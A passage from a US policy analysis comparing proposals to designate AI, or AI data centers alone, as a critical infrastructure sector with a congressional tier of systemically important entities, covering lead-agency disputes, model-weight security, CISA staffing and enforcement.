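CISA's staff shortage would also limit the main alternative to the tier, which is to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. A president could do that without Congress. A sector would cover the whole industry instead of a few companies, but it would require much less of each company. In the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a sector for all of AI, and the American Security Project proposed one only for data centers.

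### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation would include every organization, facility and technology whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It divides the sector into four parts:

- **Models and software:** the design, training and testing of models, and the model weights. Frontier labs do most of this work.
- **Computing facilities:** data centers and the hardware inside them.
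- **Chips:** the companies that design and make AI chips, and their suppliers.
- **Delivery:** the platforms through which customers use the models.

Energy, water and telecommunications would stay in their own sectors, except for anything built specifically for AI. The new sector would therefore include the cables that connect AI data centers and the power plants on their sites.

The group argues that AI passes the four-part test CISA proposed in 2021. The parts of the sector share a common function. Because a few companies make the models that many others build on, one compromised model could cause debilitating harm. No existing authority manages these risks at the scale of the country's AI use. Finally, coordination would help because a lab can protect its own systems but can't defend its suppliers and customers.

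The argument about gaps in existing rules is the strongest. State laws let labs set their own level of security, and federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The argument about debilitating harm is weaker, because there is much more evidence that operators use AI than that they could not manage without it.

The failed attempt to create a space sector is an awkward precedent for an AI sector. CSC 2.0 recommended a space sector in 2023, but President Biden left it out of his 2024 memorandum. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense. They also turned down a bioeconomy sector because its risks were not distinctive enough.

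Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has dangers other industries do not, such as the theft of model weights and the "poisoning" of training data, in which an attacker alters the data so that a model learns the wrong thing. This is a good answer to the objection about the bioeconomy but a weaker one to the objection about space, because the group's own case depends on AI being closely tied to government, defense, banking and energy.

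Under the proposal, a presidential memorandum would bring the sector under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents and require the intelligence agencies to study threats to it. It would also let the lead agency coordinate the use of laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. The group separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, because a memorandum alone could not make the labs meet them.

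The proposal calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency but does not name one. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA makes the most sense, partly because it has experience with security problems that cross industries.

### A narrower sector for data centers

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends that President Trump amend National Security Memorandum 22 to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. It would use the size threshold in Executive Order 14318 to focus on the largest and most strategic facilities.

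It mainly argues that no federal agency is responsible for studying risks to data centers, working with their owners or leading the response to an attack. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, made the same complaint, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security leads both the information technology and communications sectors, which gives data centers some coverage, but that does not make anyone specifically responsible for protecting them.

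The American Security Project describes several problems such an agency could address. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Owners rarely report break-ins. A large facility can draw up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from a small utility with few IT staff, and no federal body deals with the connection between facility and utility. An attacker who manipulated a data center's workload could change its power use by more than 100 megawatts, enough to risk failures elsewhere on the grid.

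The group therefore wants a permanent body, led by CISA, in which the agencies for water, energy, communications and data centers would map these dependencies and hold joint exercises. This body is probably the most useful part of the plan, and the agencies could set it up by agreement without creating a new AI sector.

A data center sector would be much easier to define than an AI sector, because officials can count buildings above a certain size. Creating one would also fit Andersen's view that AI's supporting infrastructure is more clearly critical than AI itself. But the sector would leave out the labs' models and staff, so it would do little to stop a thief from copying weights with a stolen password.

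The American Security Project also overstates what creating an AI sector would do. It says lead agencies have the authority to set minimum security requirements, but in most sectors any binding requirements come from other laws. CISA could recommend that data center owners run background checks, but it would need Congress to make them compulsory.

### Objections to a sector

The broader proposal would put very different businesses in one sector. Kolasky, the former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* that running AI models draws on five existing sectors: information technology, critical manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. A gas-fired power plant on a data center's site could answer to both the Department of Energy and the new AI agency. A sector this broad would add to the vagueness that the Mercatus Center already criticizes in critical infrastructure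 policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a partial solution, in which CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what people use them for and how much harm they could do, then use the results to decide which companies belong in the sector. That would keep out trivial cases, and it would make the sector more like the tier, since officials would select companies by the consequences of failure.

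Agencies are likely to fight over who leads, as Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, predicted. He told Johnson that the attempt to create a space sector had run into the same trouble because everyone in government had to agree on the lead agency. In May 2026, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) was already describing a dispute over whether the testing of advanced AI belonged in the Commerce Department or elsewhere.

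President Trump's June order on frontier models did not settle the matter. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the order relied on the Treasury Department to lead even though Treasury lacks the expertise. The Commerce Department claimed broad authority over access to AI models, although the order gave it only a consultative role in designing the tests. In November, experts told Geller that the White House's AI task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators because it did not include CISA.

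These disputes are a reason to expect delay, but not a strong reason to reject an AI sector. A president can name a lead agency over the others' objections, but would find it harder to make Commerce, Treasury and the National Security Agency share what they know with an agency that some of them wanted to keep out.

A new sector could also exist mostly in name. The administration's latest budget request would cut as many as 766 more full-time positions at CISA, even though the agency plans to hire, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The broader proposal could bring in many companies, each entitled to request free services that CISA is already cutting back. Kolasky warned Johnson against simply adding another sector, because the existing sixteen are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

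Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months pushing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about American citizens. In his account, lobbyists want the critical infrastructure designation because it would expand both funding and surveillance.

The companies have a legitimate reason to want warnings. The American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other data center equipment with homemade explosives. But a channel for reporting bomb threats could also carry the names of people who speak against a data center at a town meeting. Neither proposal for an AI sector includes limits to prevent this, and a president who created the sector should add them. Congress should do the same if it enacts the tier, since designated companies would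 also receive intelligence about threats.

### The case for the tier

Nobody appears to have proposed a frontier lab by name for the Solarium tier. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to identify "AI-specific Systemically Important Entities" within the new AI sector it proposes, but doesn't say which companies it means. Kolasky wrote that any selection of systemically important infrastructure must take account of AI and its suppliers. His prediction about OpenAI and Anthropic concerned critical infrastructure in general, a much larger category. The case for putting labs in the tier, and any comparison with a sector, therefore has to be inferred from the Solarium draft and arguments made for other purposes.

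*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most relevant of these arguments. It argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Many proposed laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training computation an increasingly poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model, but it beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it had been trained to reason before answering. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would almost certainly not have applied to it, because the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A law could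 instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Rules about models also miss dangers that arise elsewhere in the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples:

- A foreign adversary steals an "algorithmic secret", such as a new training method, and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- A developer fails to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems.
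- A developer quietly abolishes an internal control that was meant to prevent such failures.

AI labs have been compared to banks. A manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a medicine that has left the factory more dangerous, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A lab that serves hundreds of millions of people is similar to a bank, because an attacker who finds a new weakness in its systems could harm all those people at once.

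Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in a calendar year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Officials could get to know that many companies well, whereas a sector might have thousands of members.

Their argument supports choosing companies, but it does not fully support the Solarium method of choosing them. A spending threshold is automatic, so a lab could dispute little except its accounts. The Solarium tier would require the secretary of homeland security to judge how much harm a lab's failure would do, which could prompt the kind of lawsuit MetLife won against financial regulators. But a lab could spend $1 billion on research before any hospital or utility depended on it, so spending better indicates whether a lab has something worth stealing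 than whether the country could manage without its service.

The Solarium draft also does less than Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because it designates facilities, systems and assets. If the secretary listed a lab's model weights but not its training methods, the lab could argue that the security standards did not cover the methods. Langevin's amendment fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning better because it designated companies.

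The tier's other main advantage is that the secretary would not have to define the AI industry. A lab, a chip designer and a data center operator could each be judged on what would happen if that company stopped working properly. CISA chose about 100 companies for security talks in 2026 without first classifying them by industry.

In principle, the government could also tailor the duties to each company. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft allows only limited tailoring, because it permits extra standards only for whole sectors. Sector boundaries would therefore matter again if the secretary wanted special rules for model weights.

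### Objections to the tier

The most serious objection to the tier is that it does not exist in law. Congress declined to enact even the weak versions of 2021 and 2022, and without a statute the government can only make another list. A president could create an AI sector soon and without Congress, so its supporters can reasonably argue that this modest measure is worth more than a stronger one that may never pass.

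The tier would not settle which agency leads on AI either. The Department of Homeland Security would take charge by default, because no other agency clearly regulates the security of AI labs. Commerce and Treasury would have the same reasons to resist this as they would if the president put the department in charge of a new AI sector.

A tier limited to the best-known labs would also leave out their suppliers. In HSToday, Kolasky lists companies that AI has made more important, including the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the data center companies Equinix and Digital Realty Trust, and Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment. The secretary could designate these too, but each would take one of the 120 places. For undesignated suppliers, the government would rely on the labs' reports. It might learn from them that every lab buys cooling controls from the same manufacturer, but the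 reports would not require the manufacturer to fix anything.

Designation might also help the chosen companies against their competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold protects start-ups by sparing them the cost of compliance. It would spare them the duties, but it would also exclude them from the support that is part of the Solarium bargain. If the same kind of attack hit a designated lab and a small rival, the lab might be able to use the liability shield while the rival faced ruinous lawsuits. Hospitals and banks might also treat a place on the public register as an endorsement.

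This advantage would be modest for most start-ups, which do not compete directly with frontier labs, but it could matter more to a company trying to become one. Congress could reduce the advantage by letting undesignated companies apply for the tier, as technology providers can under the European Union's financial rules, or by offering the shield to any developer that met the same standards.

### The sector and the tier compared

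The table compares the sector that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes with the tier in the later Solarium draft.

| | AI sector | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially the whole industry, from chip factories to AI platforms | Up to 120 companies from all industries, perhaps including a few labs |
| Legal authority | A presidential memorandum | An act of Congress |
| Speed | Quick once the agencies agree on a leader | Several years after Congress acts |
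| Duties | Incident reports once CISA finishes its rule; other standards need legislation | Security standards, a yearly certificate, supplier reports |
| Support | A council, free CISA services, intelligence studies | Warnings within 5 days or 24 hours, priority help, a liability shield |
| Theft of weights | Clearly part of the lead agency's job, but no power to require protection | Doubtful as a ground for designation, but binding rules are possible afterward |

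A new sector would be faster to create than a tier of designated firms, but that advantage is easy to exaggerate. The president could sign a memorandum in an afternoon, yet the space proposal circulated in the government for years and still failed. Under the Solarium draft, the imaginary pipeline company signed its first certificate in the middle of the fourth year after enactment, and a lab would probably wait at least as long for rules on model weights. Four years is a long time to wait if, as Pendleton and colleagues warn, safeguards will become much more expensive once operators have built AI into their systems.

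A new AI sector could quickly give labs an agency to contact and a council to join. These would help a lab that wants to improve its security and lacks information about attackers, but would change little at one that has the information and prefers to spend the money on training its next model.

The sector's advantage on theft is that the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal explicitly includes model weights, so nobody would have to argue about whether a stolen model "impairs" the lab that made it. But only the tier would let the government fine a lab for protecting its weights poorly.

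### Four companies under each system

Suppose a leading AI lab sells models to hospitals and government agencies and rents its computing power from cloud companies. A broad AI sector would include the lab from the first day. The lab could join the sector's council and receive warnings, but it could go on protecting its model weights as before. A sector for data centers would cover the cloud companies but not the lab. Designating the lab under the tier would change the most there, but it is doubtful that the secretary could justify doing so on the evidence of 2026.

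**A data center operator** owns thirty sites where several labs and cloud providers run their machines. The broad sector would cover all thirty, and the narrower one only those above the size threshold. The operator would also be a stronger candidate for the tier than most labs, because losing its largest sites could interrupt many services at once. The secretary could designate only those sites.

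The tier's standards deal only with cybersecurity, so they would protect the operator's cooling and power controls from hackers but could not require stronger fences or more backup generators. The American Security Project is at least as worried about power failures, intruders and military attacks like Iran's on Amazon's data centers as it is about hacking. A new AI sector could plan for all these dangers, although the operator would be free to ignore the plans.

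A chip designer whose chips are made at a factory in Asia and used in most AI data centers would fall under the broad sector but not the data center sector. If the company shut down for a week, the chips already installed would keep working, so the risk of an outage is a weak reason to put it in the tier. The risk of a corrupted update to the software that runs those chips is a much stronger reason, because such an update could disable data centers across the country.

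The factory would be hard to regulate under any of these systems. A council in Washington can't direct a foreign manufacturer, and the secretary would struggle to enforce standards against one. The government would at least learn from the chip designer's supplier reports how much depends on the factory.

Suppose a start-up of fifteen people adapts a freely downloadable model to summarize patient records for forty clinics. The definition proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation has no minimum size, so it would cover the start-up, although officials might exclude the company after classifying its product. Free security advice would help the start-up more than it would help a lab that can hire its own experts. The start-up would fall outside the tier and below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold.

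That is the right result for this start-up, whose failure would inconvenience forty clinics, but it would be wrong if a lab had given a company of the same size a full copy of a secret model to run on its own machines, because a thief would target the least protected copy. Rules on model weights should therefore apply wherever the weights are stored, by making a designated lab responsible for how its partners store them.

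### Combining the two

The government could create both. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an AI sector with a small group of systemically important companies inside it. National Security Memorandum 22 already lets each lead agency nominate companies for CISA's list, so a new lead agency for AI could nominate the leading labs without legislation. This would add little, because the Department of Homeland Security, as the lead agency for information technology, can already nominate them, and being listed gives a company priority but imposes no duties.

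A separate AI sector would be more useful if Congress had also enacted the Solarium draft. Extra rules on model weights would then apply mostly to companies that have models to protect, and the secretary would not have to write exclusions for the software and equipment makers in the information technology sector.

Another option is for CISA to bring Anthropic and OpenAI into the information technology sector through ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for its work with industry, and then put them on its list of systemically important companies. Hayden told Johnson that the framework also lets CISA quickly call meetings about new threats.

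This route would avoid the dispute over which companies belong to the AI industry and most of the dispute over which agency should lead, since the Department of Homeland Security already leads the sector. It would give the labs most of the voluntary benefits of a new sector much sooner. It would also be compatible with any later law creating the tier, because Congress could impose duties on companies that CISA already knew.

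This option also has weaknesses. Andersen doubts that AI models are infrastructure, so he may not want to use the power for labs. The labs would share the council with software and equipment companies, which might have little interest in model weights. Kolasky thinks it is too early to say whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the system it replaced. Even so, this option seems the best first step for the labs, because it would take few resources and would not stop a president from creating a sector later.

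The case for a new sector is stronger for data centers. They depend heavily on power and water, their owners rarely report break-ins, and they have no clear federal lead under the information technology sector. If a president created only one AI-related sector, a narrow one for large data centers would do more good than a broad one for the whole industry.

### Who would vote and enforce for AI

If Congress passed the Solarium draft, the agencies would still have to work out who would represent AI on the oversight council. The draft gives one vote to "each of the sixteen sectors", so a seventeenth sector would have no vote until Congress changed the number.

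Labs in the information technology sector would have a different problem, because that sector has no security regulator to cast its vote. Its seat might stay empty, or the secretary of homeland security might claim it because the department leads the sector. Either way, the secretary's veto as chair would matter more than the seat.

The secretary would also handle enforcement against a lab, and can bring a case when a company "is not subject to regulation by another Federal agency". Read literally, that clause would exclude almost every company, because the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive practices across most of the economy. The drafters must have meant security regulation, since the same passage describes the other agencies as regulating security. A lab facing a large fine would still argue for the literal reading, which Congress could prevent by adding two words to limit the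 clause to security regulation.

If Congress gave the Commerce Department power over the security of AI models, Commerce could cast the vote for an AI sector, and any extra rules on model weights would need its agreement. It would also normally bring the enforcement cases.

A lab would then have good reason to lobby for the department it expected to be more lenient. If Congress enacts the tier, it should name the security regulator for AI in the same law. Otherwise the first case against a lab could become a dispute over which department had the authority to bring it.
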